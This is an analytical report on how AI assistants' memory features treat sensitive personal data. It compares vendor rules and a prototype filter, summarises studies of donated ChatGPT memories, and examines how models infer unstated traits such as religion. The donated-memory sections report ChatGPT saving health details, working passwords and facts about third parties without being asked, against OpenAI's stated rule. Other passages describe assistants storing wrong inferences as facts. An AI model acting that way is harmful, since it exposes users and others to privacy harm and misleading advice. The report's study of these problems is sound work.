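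| Finances | No | Details that give access to an account | Never for account numbers; the rest not named | Not named | Never |
| Immigration status | No | Yes | Never | Not named | Never |
| Government ID numbers | No | Yes | Never | Not named | Never |
| Criminal history | Separate rule, Article 10 | No | Never | On request | Never |
| Precise location | No | Yes | Not named | On request | Never for addresses |

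Most of what Anthropic and Mozilla add to the European list is information that a thief could use, such as account numbers, or that could get somebody into trouble with the authorities. California's list has several of the same entries. Mozilla's list covers the most financial information, including debts, salaries and mortgages as well as account numbers. By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Memory space*, a help page for the Chinese assistant Kimi, suggests asking the assistant to remember an employee ID ("Note my employee ID is 9527"), though a thief could do less with that than with a passport number.

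Union membership is the most obvious omission, since both legal lists include it and neither Anthropic's nor Mozilla's does. American companies writing for mostly American users may not have thought of it, but Article 9 still protects this information about their European users. The GPT-5 instructions include it, as does *User memory*, a help page from another small vendor. None of the three lists in the table names genetic or biometric data, although some of it would fall under health.

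Anthropic's and Mozilla's lists are also open-ended. Anthropic's ends with "other similar areas", and Mozilla's begins with a statement that sensitive information is not limited to its entries. Article 9 is a closed list, which makes sense because companies facing heavy fines need to know what the law forbids. A memory filter can be vaguer, since leaving out a harmless fact usually means only that the user has to repeat an explanation. An open list also lets the model protect facts that nobody thought to name, such as Adam's remark about feeling like a failure. But Adam can't predict what Claude will save, and an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic has broken its own rule. More published examples, like the ten in Mozilla's code, would help with both problems.

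### Refusing, waiting to be asked and keeping quiet

Refusing to store a fact even on request makes sense when the fact is dangerous in the wrong hands and seldom improves an answer, such as a passport number, which users can look up when they need it. Immigration status is a harder case because someone on a work visa may need different advice about jobs, travel and benefits. Claude doesn't store it, so they have to mention the visa every time or risk an answer meant for a citizen. Anthropic gives only "safety and privacy" as its reason. A better reason might be that, if the wrong person obtained a stored note about someone's status, it could do far more harm than having to repeat the information.

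The GPT-5 instructions let users make an exception for one fact by asking ChatGPT to remember it. This is precise, but Dash and colleagues found that people seldom make such requests. An assistant that followed this kind of rule would therefore save almost nothing in these categories for most users.

Google's rule is closest to a third approach, in which the assistant has access to a sensitive fact but doesn't raise it unprompted. That suits Gemini, because the fact is often in the user's email already and a memory filter can't remove it from there. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option does much the same for a single fact. Such rules can spare the user embarrassment, but they don't help if somebody breaks into the account. The fact might also still influence an answer that doesn't mention it.

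### Adam's facts under two rules

Suppose all six facts about Adam come up in conversation, and he hasn't asked the assistant to remember any of them or changed any settings.

| The fact | Claude's default rule | GPT-5 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| He has coeliac disease | Not saved | Not saved |
| He orders from a halal butcher | Open: is this shopping or religion? | May be saved, since it doesn't state his religion |
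| He mentions his husband's name | Probably saved, among the people in his life | Open: "husband" comes close to stating his orientation |
| He has missed two rent payments | Probably saved | May be saved, if it seems useful for long enough |
| He attends trade union meetings | Open: is this a "similar area"? | Not saved |
| He says he feels like a failure at work | Open: is this health? | Probably not saved, as too personal or short-lived |

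Adam's coeliac disease is the only fact that both rules clearly exclude, and it is the one he would most like an assistant to remember. Both rules may allow the assistant to remember his missed rent, which could stop him from getting his next flat. Mozilla's filter should exclude the missed rent because debt is on its list, but it might allow the union meetings.

An assistant could save "prefers gluten-free recipes" instead of a user's diagnosis of celiac disease. That note would be less revealing, since many people avoid gluten without being ill, and it would be enough for most recipes. But without knowing about the disease, the assistant may treat the diet as a matter of taste and include soy sauce, which often contains wheat.

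### Lists for advertising

The company list closest to Article 9 is Meta's, which covers advertising. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has in most regions used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements they see, so someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta (2025) excludes seven topics from advertising: health, political views, religious views, philosophical beliefs, racial or ethnic origin, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The list omits only three of the Article 9 categories: genetic data, biometric data and sex life. Meta's privacy policy, in a copy that ConductAtlas captured, describes the same seven topics as "information with special protections".

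Meta's list has the weaknesses of the law it resembles. It covers Adam's union meetings but not his missed rent, so a chat about his debts could bring him advertisements for loans. Meta mentions only advertisements in the exclusion, although it also uses conversations to recommend posts and videos. It doesn't explain whether a chat about gluten-free bread counts as a chat about health.

OpenAI's main restriction is on where advertisements appear, and it covers "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the company's promises as "vague and easily reinterpreted", and the word "like" leaves it unclear whether a chat about religion or a union would count. OpenAI is stricter about medical records that people connect to ChatGPT, which it doesn't use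 to target advertisements at all. OpenAI says it also did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Under Meta's restriction on use, a chat about Adam's diagnosis should not influence later advertisements, but an unrelated advertisement could appear right below the chat. OpenAI's restriction on placement has the opposite gap. A company could adopt both restrictions. Mistral had a simpler rule for its older memory feature. It used no memories for advertising, so it didn't have to decide which ones were sensitive.

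### Who decides what is useful

Anthropic defends its opt-in setting by arguing that "what some consider sensitive, others may consider useful for Claude to remember". The small trial of Fence by Xu and colleagues supports this, since participants disagreed about which categories to keep out of memory. People's circumstances also differ, so Adam might be happy for an assistant to remember his illness, while someone who shares an account with a gossiping relative might not.

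One objection is that a setting makes users responsible for a judgement they are poorly equipped to make. To choose well, Adam would have to predict which notes the assistant will write and when they might come up again. Many people also never open the settings.

The seriousness of this objection depends on the default. If Adam does nothing, Claude should kehis listed facts out of memory, and he will have to repeat some of them. With ChatGPT, a sensitive fact may enter memory if he does nothing, and OpenAI advises users to check the settings or remember to open a temporary chat. ChatGPT therefore places a heavier burden on users, even though it offers plenty of controls.

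Anthropic's setting is still too broad. For Claude to remember his coeliac disease, Adam must also let it save notes about his politics, his religion and perhaps his low moods, then delete the ones he doesn't want. Separate settings for each topic would be better. Letting him approve a single fact when it comes up would be best, and closer to the specific consent that the GDPR requires. Claude's notices are a step towards this, but the first appears just after Claude has declined to save something, when a user is especially likely to agree to the whole group.

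On a company account, both the employer and the employee have to allow sensitive topics before Claude saves any. The account's owners can't view an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export them, so an employee might reasonably leave the setting off at work and turn it on at home. If a user turns the setting on and mentions that his husband is ill, Claude may save that too, even though the husband has no say in the setting.

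## How a remark is sorted, and what ends up stored

A rule against saving health information takes effect only once a program decides which remarks are about health. Apart from Mozilla, the companies publish little about how their programs do this. Xu and colleagues describe each step of Fence, the prototype filter they built around their 15 categories.

### One remark through Fence

Suppose Adam is rewriting his CV with an assistant that uses Fence, and he types that he feels like a failure at work. He already made the main decision when he first opened the program. It showed him the 15 categories, all switched on, and let him switch off any he was happy for the assistant to remember.

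Fence stores Adam's message in a database and passes it to a classifier, a model that assigns labels. This model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough to run locally instead of on a technology company's servers. It outputs a separate yes or no for each of 15 categories, so a message can get several labels or none. Adam's remark should get "negative self-image" and perhaps "emotionally vulnerable disclosure" and "career-sensitive information", but not "health information".

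Fence then compares the labels with Adam's settings. If he left a matching category switched on, the whole conversation becomes a "Vanishing" chat. Nothing in it can enter memory, and Fence deletes it from his chat list and the database after 24 hours, a period he can extend to three days or a week. A banner above the text box lists the categories Fence detected and lets him choose a different outcome. "Protected" keeps the chat in his history but out of memory, and "Normal" lets the assistant remember it. If Adam overlooks the banner, his work on the CV will be deleted the next day along with the remark.

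Fence sends the conversation to Google's Gemini to get a reply, so running the classifier locally does not keep the remark away from technology companies. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out risks on the provider's side, such as staff access, training and security breaches. Fence is meant to protect Adam from unwanted references in later answers and from people who get into his account.

The wording of the categories strongly affects how the classifier sorts the other facts about Adam. Under its instructions, the classifier should not infer beliefs that a message doesn't state or directly support, so it should not label an order from a halal butcher as religious. But the examples of financial information include "purchases", so Fence might still keep the order out of memory.

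Fence also classifies only the messages that users type, so it would not check the butcher's receipts in Adam's email or the union meetings in his calendar. Xu and colleagues recommend placing such a filter where information enters memory, so that emails and documents go through the same check as typed remarks.

### How often the classifier is right

To test the sorting, Xu and colleagues put together 1,300 messages. Each of the 15 categories had 50 synthetic messages and 20 from real users, and another 250 messages contained nothing sensitive. Three researchers decided whether each category applied to each message, which produced 19,500 decisions, and the majority view counted as correct. Four models then did the same task.

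| Model | Share of correct labels that it found | Share of its labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, used in Fence | 81.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% |

Fence's classifier missed about 18% of the labels it should have assigned, and nearly a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. The two larger commercial models missed far fewer, but they were no better at avoiding wrong labels.

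These figures are per label, not per message. If the classifier misses "emotionally vulnerable" in Adam's remark but finds "negative self-image", Fence still protects the conversation. A wrong label does no damage when a correct one has already triggered the protection. The share of sensitive messages that go unprotected could therefore be lower than 18%.

Some of the errors come from unclear categories. The three researchers disagreed with each other on 1,317 of the decisions, and all four models did much worse on those than on the rest. The researchers disagreed most about adverse life events, for example over whether a severe injury at work counted as one. A clearer definition might solve that problem, but a better model would not.

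### When sensitive facts are rare

Most of the test messages were sensitive, but most of what people type to an assistant is not. This difference greatly affects how a filter performs in practice, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an assistant is about to save 1,000 notes, of which 70 are sensitive. Its filter blocks 90% of the sensitive notes and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 63 sensitive notes, misses 7, and blocks about 47 of the 930 harmless ones. More than four in ten of the blocked notes are harmless, even though the filter lets 95% of harmless notes through.

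The table also includes a stricter filter, which catches 97% of sensitive notes but wrongly flags 15% of the others, and the original filter in a case with far fewer sensitive notes.

| Filter | Sensitive notes per 1,000 | Sensitive notes missed | Harmless notes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 7 | About 47 |
| Stricter | 70 | About 2 | About 140 |
| Original | 7 | About 1 | About 50 |

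In the last case, nearly nine in ten of the blocked notes are harmless. A company that advertised its filter as "95% accurate" would tell users very little about either kind of mistake.

Xu and colleagues argue that a filter should lean towards blocking too much, since a user can add a useful fact back, while an unwanted memory is harder to undo. This is convincing for Fence, because its banner tells users what it has excluded, but less so for an assistant that drops notes silently. Adam might not discover that the note about his coeliac disease was missing until the assistant suggested a soup containing barley.

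That mistake wouldn't count as an error in the test, which measures how well a model applies the categories. A classifier that labels coeliac disease as health information is right, whether or not Adam wants the assistant to remember it. Fence lets him overrule the result because the categories don't account for his wishes.

### Fifteen people try the filter

Xu and colleagues tested Fence in one-hour video sessions with 15 people who used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. Each participant tried two versions of the same program, one with ordinary controls for viewing and deleting memories and one that also had Fence. Both versions came with 12 saved memories and 8 past conversations, because half an hour with an empty account would have been unrealistic. The researchers wrote each participant a fictional situation similar to the one they had reported,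 so nobody had to type in the real details again.

Only three of the 15 participants found the memory controls without help, although the researchers had asked them to deal with information they wouldn't want remembered. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible higher up in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the reply.

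With Fence, 12 of the 15 participants found it easier to understand what the assistant would remember and why. The median rating for this rose from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, and the rating for trust rose from 3 to 4. Usability ratings also improved slightly. Participants reported a little less mental effort, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because choosing categories also takes effort.

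The study is good evidence that people understand a rule they set in advance better than a list they have to clean up afterwards, but weaker evidence that the rule has no downside for them. Xu and colleagues point out that participants did not feel they lost useful capability under the stronger protection. However, people usually notice a missing memory weeks later, when they have to explain something again, and a single session with an invented problem was unlikely to reveal that. The ratings also measured how well protected people felt, and they would still feel protected if the classifier missed something and nobody noticed.

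### Whole conversations or single facts

Fence excludes an entire conversation because of one sensitive remark. This helps because the rest of the conversation often reveals the remark. If a filter removed only the words "coeliac disease" from a chat that also discussed barley, blood tests and a biopsy, the assistant could easily work out what was missing.

Filtering whole conversations also gives the classifier more than one chance to catch sensitive information. Suppose it misses one sensitive message in ten, and Adam mentions his illness in three messages. If the mistakes were independent, it would miss all three only once in a thousand times. But a classifier that misclassifies a phrase once will probably do so again, so the benefit is smaller.

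Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and the mistakes are again independent, a harmless chat of 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag. The real figure would be lower because mistakes tend to cluster, but the risk will always be higher for long conversations than for short ones. One participant noted that some chats run for months or years, so a single remark could exclude a great deal of unrelated material. Another wanted Fence to remove only the identifying details and keep the rest.

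Filtering individual notes, as Firefox does, avoids most of that loss. But it depends more on recognising each sensitive fact and judging what the remaining notes reveal together. Xu and colleagues suggest using category rules by default, and protecting single facts instead where excluding the whole conversation would lose useful context. For Adam's CV, the assistant would remember his work history but not how he felt about it.

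A third option is to change the remark before the assistant receives it. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that suggests a less personal wording, such as replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested it on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save something. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated at least 94% of the new versions as less personal, and the answers usually stayed similar.

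The test was small, and the method suits some questions better than others. Adam could ask how people cope with feeling like a failure without mentioning himself. But if he asks for dinner ideas without mentioning gluten, the assistant may suggest meals that contain it.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Fence is a prototype, so it can't show what a commercial assistant saves in ordinary use. To study that, researchers have relied on people who download and donate their ChatGPT history.

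Dash and colleagues analysed chat histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the histories for traces of the tool ChatGPT used to save memories, and found 2,050 memories from 65 of the donors. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these without being asked.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every memory. It labeled 7% of them as containing special category data. Of the participants who had any memories, 54%, or about 35 people, had at least one of this kind. Health was the most common type, appearing in 61% of the memories with special category data, and 35% of participants had a memory about it.

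GPT-4o also labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data. That is too low as an estimate of how many contain personal data in the legal sense, because the labelling instructions gave a user's language preference as an example of non-personal information. The figure is closer to the share of memories that contain names or other identifying details.

The true share of memories containing special category data could also be well above or below 7%. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. Both figures are averages across personal data and special category data, so they don't show how reliable the labels were for special category data alone. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, which matters when a category is rare. If 7% of memories contained special category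 data, a labeller who never marked any would still be right 93% of the time.

Of the memories, 52% contained what Dash and colleagues call psychological information, meaning something about the user's state of mind. This label was more reliable, since the researchers agreed with the model 93% of the time, but it is also very broad. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, such as a preference or a goal, and one example in the paper records that a user didn't know what a Gantt chart was.

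Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological memories, or about 7% of all memories, which makes them roughly as common as everything on the Article 9 list combined. One user's memory included a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions", which is very close to Adam's remark.

Most of the memories were faithful to what people had typed. When GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's earlier messages and memories, it classified 77% as direct statements or paraphrases and another 14% as logical inferences. It found little or no support for the remaining 9%, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that it had no access to.

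### Passwords, prescriptions and other people

GPT-5 labelled Garimella's larger set of 12,112 memories, which came from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works. Names appeared in 14.6%, and family details in 3.7%.

Eighty-four memories, or 0.7%, belonging to 46 users, fell into a category that Garimella calls "highly sensitive". Six concerned passwords, and two of those contained working credentials, including the username and password for a student's database. Another 23 contained medical records, such as a list of six medicines with their doses. One described missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing the property. No one needs an assistant to remember a password in later conversations about other subjects, and a simple password detector could have caught at least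 the more obvious ones.

Garimella was more surprised by how much ChatGPT had stored about other people. The 703 memories with identifying details about someone else belonged to 205 users, more than one in four. These details included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners.

Garimella writes that these people cannot ask for deletion. In Europe they do have rights over data about them, but those rights are hard to use. Adam's husband would first have to learn that the note existed, and OpenAI would then have to find it in someone else's account.

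An assistant should not keep all facts about other people out of memory, because many of them are also facts about the user. The collection includes doctors' recommendations for users' conditions and colleagues' opinions of users. Fence's categories cover other people, but one participant warned that users might think a label such as "personal identifying information" refers only to their own information. Filters and their settings should make clear whose information they protect.

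Notes that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of three notes about one user: they are from Berlin, they are a senior data engineer at SAP, and their wife Maria is expecting a second child. Together, these might be enough to find the person online. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of being identified from their notes and 2.3% at high risk. A filter that checks each note separately would miss this risk.

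### Why one analysis finds ten times as much as the other

The two analyses counted different things, so the gap between 7% and 0.7% doesn't show that sensitive memories are ten times as common among Europeans and Americans. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a third measure and got 41%, apparently with the same 766 donors as Garimella.

| Analysis | What counted | Share of memories |
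|---|---|---|
| Garimella | Passwords, account details, medical records, and situations such as addiction, trauma or financial distress | 0.7% |
| Dash and colleagues | The Article 9 list | 7% |
| Zaman and Hoque | Health disclosures, including age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question | 41% |

Dash and colleagues would treat a plain note that Adam has coeliac disease as sensitive, and so would Zaman and Hoque. Garimella probably would not, because the medical records in that study had more clinical detail. Garimella might be the only one to treat Adam's missed rent as sensitive, as a sign of financial distress, and Dash and colleagues might be the only ones to treat his union meetings as sensitive.

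The 41% is the hardest figure to interpret. Llama 3.3 labelled nearly two-thirds of the memories counted in it as age, gender or occupation. The model also gave each memory a risk score, and gave 82% of all memories the score reserved for those with no personal health data. It must therefore have given that score to more than half of the memories it labelled as health disclosures.

Even the number of requests found depends on the method. Zaman and Hoque searched users' messages for words such as "remember" in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and linked 4.6% of memories to a request. Garimella used a model and found signs of a request in 0.6%. The word search may have counted messages that included "store" or "forget" for other reasons, and the model may have missed some requests.

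The analyses also differ in their donors, labelling models and how carefully the results were checked. Garimella did the work in a few hours for less than $10 and describes it as a first pass. There is no good reason to treat either figure as the rate for ChatGPT as a whole until someone applies the same list to both collections.

### Did ChatGPT follow its own rule?

Donated memories show that OpenAI's 2024 rule against saving sensitive information unasked did not always work. Dash and colleagues counted about 144 memories that contained special category data, but users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 requests had concerned special category data, about 60 such memories would have been saved without a request. Only very large labeling errors could bring that number down to zero.

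This doesn't show how often the rule failed, which would also require counting the sensitive remarks that ChatGPT could have saved but didn't. Zaman and Hoque come closest to such a count because they labelled 179,057 conversations as well as the memories. Overall, there was about one memory record for every 25 conversations. If ChatGPT had been avoiding sensitive health details, records about them should have been much rarer than that.

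There was about one memory record for every 23 conversations labelled as disclosing a stigmatised condition, such as mental illness, addiction or a sexually transmitted infection. For physical symptoms, there was about one for every 49. The lower rate for physical symptoms could be a sign of a filter, but a cough is also short-lived, so ChatGPT would have less reason to keep a record of it. The comparison is rough because each conversation and each record got only one main label, but it gives no sign that ChatGPT was avoiding the most stigmatised conditions.

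By Zaman and Hoque's scoring, high-risk health details appeared in 3.6% of the conversations and 3.6% of the memory records. These equal shares don't support their conclusion that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps such details.

The figures also depend on who agreed to give researchers their chat histories, often for money. People with the most to hide may have refused, which would make the figures too low. But Dash and colleagues recruited regular users, who had given ChatGPT more chances to save something sensitive than occasional users would have, so their figures for the share of people affected may be too high for users in general.

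The rules also changed while these memories were accumulating. A note from 2024 and one from late 2025 may have come from different models with different instructions, so a single percentage can hide an improvement or a decline. OpenAI's newer help page, which warns that sensitive information can appear in memory, came after the donated conversations. It would be unfair to excuse the older notes because of that page, or to judge today's notes by the promise from 2024.

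Finally, a memory that the user didn't request may still be welcome. The labels record what a note contains and whether the user asked for it, but not whether the user was glad to have it. Adam never asked the assistant to remember his coeliac disease, but he would be annoyed if it forgot. Researchers would have to show users the notes stored about them and ask which ones they welcome.

Repeating these studies has become harder. ChatGPT's default memory is now the continually updated summary that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, the data users can download no longer includes memory entries. Users can still read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says it may omit details that are "unsuitable for the summary". Adam could find nothing in his summary about feeling like a failure and still get answers influenced by that detail.

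## How well models infer what a user never said

Adam has never told his assistant his religion, but it has a year of his receipts from a halal butcher, the dates of his holidays and the greetings he uses with relatives. A language model can guess his religion from these details without a hand-written rule, because halal butchers often appear near Ramadan, mosques and Muslim names in the text it learned from. If someone asks the model for Adam's likely religion, "Muslim" is the word that best fits the preceding text.

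Wording, places, habits and names can all serve as cues. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a model explain its guesses about Indian internet users. For religion, it cited searches for prayers and rituals, the choice of Urdu or Hindi script, and a taste for Pakistani or Indian television dramas. It cited premium services and business software as signs of high income, and registration for ordinary government exams as a sign of low income. The income cues often misled it, since students look up things they can't afford and rich people also make everyday searches, such as for directions. A model can also give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it made its guess.

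### From Facebook likes to Reddit posts

Software could make such guesses long before chatbots did. For *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel trained a statistical model on the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. For a Christian and a Muslim, the figure was 82%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model mostly relied on less obvious likes.

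A language model can infer personal attributes without the training data Kosinski and colleagues needed from thousands of people whose answers they already knew. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including income, location and place of birth. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, reports that the best model was right up to 85% of the time. In one example, a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" was enough to suggest Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn. However, human readers supplied the correct answers from the same users' posts, so the test left out attributes that those readers couldn't work out.

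### Accuracy on chat histories

Zaman and Garimella used data closer to an assistant's records. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, removed messages in which people declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed the attributes from the remaining messages. For 212 of the Indian users, it also guessed four more attributes.

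The table gives weighted F1 scores, which are higher when a model finds more of each group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Users | Score from chats | Score for always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1,057 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 1,057 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 1,057 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Education | 212 | 0.78 | Not reported |
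| Religion | 212 | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Monthly income | 212 | 0.56 | Not reported |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 212 | 0.52 | Not reported |

Country was the easiest to infer, partly because most Brazilians write in Portuguese. The score of 0.71 for religion may mean very little. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the same was true of these 212 people, a program that answered "Hindu" every time would have got the same score. YouTube searches were more revealing, with a score of 0.83 for religion. This matters for assistants that can connect to YouTube, such as Gemini.

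The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model correctly identified only half of the women, and it often gave technical questions as a reason for thinking someone was a man. It recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it guessed a country other than the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases, often because the person wrote fluent English or knew a lot about software.

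Other recent tests also give mixed results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi guessed users' characteristics from conversations. It beat the strategy of always naming the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared three models' guesses with personality questionnaires from 555 interviews and found clear limits. But in *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini picked the right age bracket 41% of the time using only the advertisements a person had seen, about double the 21% for a guess based on census figures.

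A stronger model can infer more from the same records than these scores show, and Llama 3.3 is well behind current models. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They took 300 profiles from an American census survey and had a model play each person in 80 conversations with an assistant, which summarised every conversation in its notes. The assistants' own models, all from 2026, then inferred 24 attributes from the notes and got 59% right on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had more time to reason, got 66% right from the same notes. Many of the attributes have only two or three possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both figures.

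### Why a strong cue can still mislead

Even when a cue is much more common among people with an attribute, most people who show the cue may not have the attribute. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users have a certain illness, and half of them make a particular request, ten times the 5% rate among other users. Out of 10,000 users, 100 of the 200 with the illness would make the request, as would 490 of the 9,800 without it. A user who makes the request therefore has about a 17% chance (100 in 590) of having the illness.

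The same calculation works for any cue. If the odds of having the attribute are 2 to 98, multiplying them by ten gives 20 to 98, which is again a probability of about 17%. A second cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by ten again only if it is independent of the first.

| Share of users with the attribute | Probability after one cue | After two independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
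| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

Cues about one person are seldom independent. Fifty receipts from the same butcher are mostly one piece of evidence about where a user shops, and they are much weaker evidence of his religion than a receipt, a holiday and a greeting together. A model that counted each receipt as a new clue would soon be almost certain of his religion, even though it might be wrong.

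Overall accuracy can also be high when a model seldom recognises a less common attribute, as Kaneko and colleagues' simulation shows. The table covers conversations in which the assistant touched on the subject and the user, who was told not to state any attributes, did not refuse to discuss it.

| Sensitive value | Correct for users who have it | Correct for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 27% | 90% |
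| Not a citizen | 23% | 94% |
| A disability | 29% | 86% |
| Unemployed | 24% | 91% |
| Income in the lowest two bands | 33% | 75% |

The models usually guessed the common answer, which protected most of the people with something to hide. Refusing to discuss a subject weakened that protection. When users refused, the models correctly identified 41% of those without insurance, up from 27%, and 71% of those with it, down from 90%. The models were partly right to treat a refusal as evidence, since uninsured users had refused three times as often as insured users. But only about 8% of Americans have no health insurance, so a refusal would raise the probability that a user is uninsured to only about 21%.

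### What a confident mistake does to the user

A guess with a 17% probability might do little harm if the assistant kept treating it as a guess. It becomes a problem when the assistant saves it to memory as a fact, such as "User has coeliac disease", because the entry doesn't show a later model how weak the evidence was. Adding a confidence rating helps only if the rating is accurate. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions for extracting facts about users. They encourage inference, tell the model to include as many attributes as possible, and reserve ratings of 0.6 to 0.89 for things that are "clearly implied or repeated hints". This scale reflects how clear the hint is without accounting for how rare the attribute is. A repeated request for gluten-free bread could get a rating of 0.7 when the true probability was far lower.

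Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. In the ordinary conversations in Kaneko and colleagues' study, 3% of the assistants' replies relied on a wrong fact from an earlier session. Users corrected the mistake in 31% of those cases. In 45%, it went back into the notes uncorrected, and in 33% the model inferred the same wrong fact again at its next check. Users instructed to keep their attributes to themselves made corrections in only 3% of cases, because correcting the assistant would have revealed the truth.

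Adam would face the same choice. If the assistant mentioned that a restaurant opens late during Ramadan, he could explain what he does or doesn't believe, or he could let the assumption stand. Most people would probably let it stand. In a trial with eight real people, Kaneko and colleagues found that participants left about 80% of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected. Some of those assumptions were no doubt true, but the study didn't record how many.

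A false note can harm Adam, which is one reason the EU's Court of Justice protects sensitive inferences even when they are wrong. He might get Ramadan recipes he has no use for, which is a nuisance. But if the assistant wrongly concluded from one good week that he was no longer short of money, it might recommend a flat he couldn't afford. He would have little chance of tracing the bad advice to the note, because it recorded something he never said.

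### Attributes inside the model

An assistant can act on an attribute even if no stored sentence mentions it. Before a model produces a word, it turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer. The butcher, the holidays and the greetings all change those numbers. If similar details appeared alongside Muslim readers in the model's training text, they can make some words more likely in the reply, such as the name of a restaurant that serves no alcohol. Deleting a note about Adam's religion might therefore change nothing if the receipts stay in the context.

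Researchers look for such patterns with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat, an early chat model from Meta. Their dashboard showed people the probes' predictions as they chatted and let them change those predictions. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which seems to show that the model's activations contain detailed information about the user.

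Garg (2026) tested that conclusion in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without the model's activations, and the classifier did almost as well.

| Attribute | Probe on the model's activations | Classifier on the wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

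The conversations were easy to classify because language models had written them while playing users with a given attribute. Some of the clues came from the style of the model that wrote the text. The accuracy of a wording classifier trained on GPT-3.5's role-play dropped to between 76% and 90% on conversations written by Llama. The probes' high accuracy therefore can't prove that the model has a representation of its user, though, as Garg points out, these results don't rule one out.

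Later studies use harder tests or more attributes. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the probes had an option for no information, so they didn't have to assign every user to a group. The study used stereotyped cues, such as liking beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes, including political orientation and the user's apparent emotional state, so its method could in principle detect something like Adam's low mood. The probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, however, generally scored below 0.3 on conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, using a version of F1 that weights every group equally. For most attributes, they still beat simple guessing in the model's later layers.

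Even if a probe reliably detects information in the activations, that information may not affect the model's reply. To test whether it does, researchers can push the activations towards one value of an attribute and see whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did with a separate set of probes. A change shows that the pattern can influence answers, but not how often it does in an ordinary chat. For Adam, a more direct test would be to ask the same question with and without the butcher's receipts and compare the replies.

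### How much a filter would have to remove

A memory filter usually looks for stated facts, so it misses the cues that let a model infer unstated ones. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk, so removing those cues also makes personalisation worse. Kaneko and colleagues measured this loss by comparing several defences. One filter blocked any message in which a simulated user stated or confirmed one of the 24 attributes. A stricter filter also blocked every detail that would help someone guess them. A third defence had a model repeatedly guess the attributes from a message and rewrite whatever gave them away. A fourth applied this rewriting only to the notes. The last simply told the assistant not to state, assume or ask about an attribute unless the user brought it up.

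The table averages the results for two open models. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for how well they followed on from earlier conversations.

| Setting | Attributes inferred correctly from the notes | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
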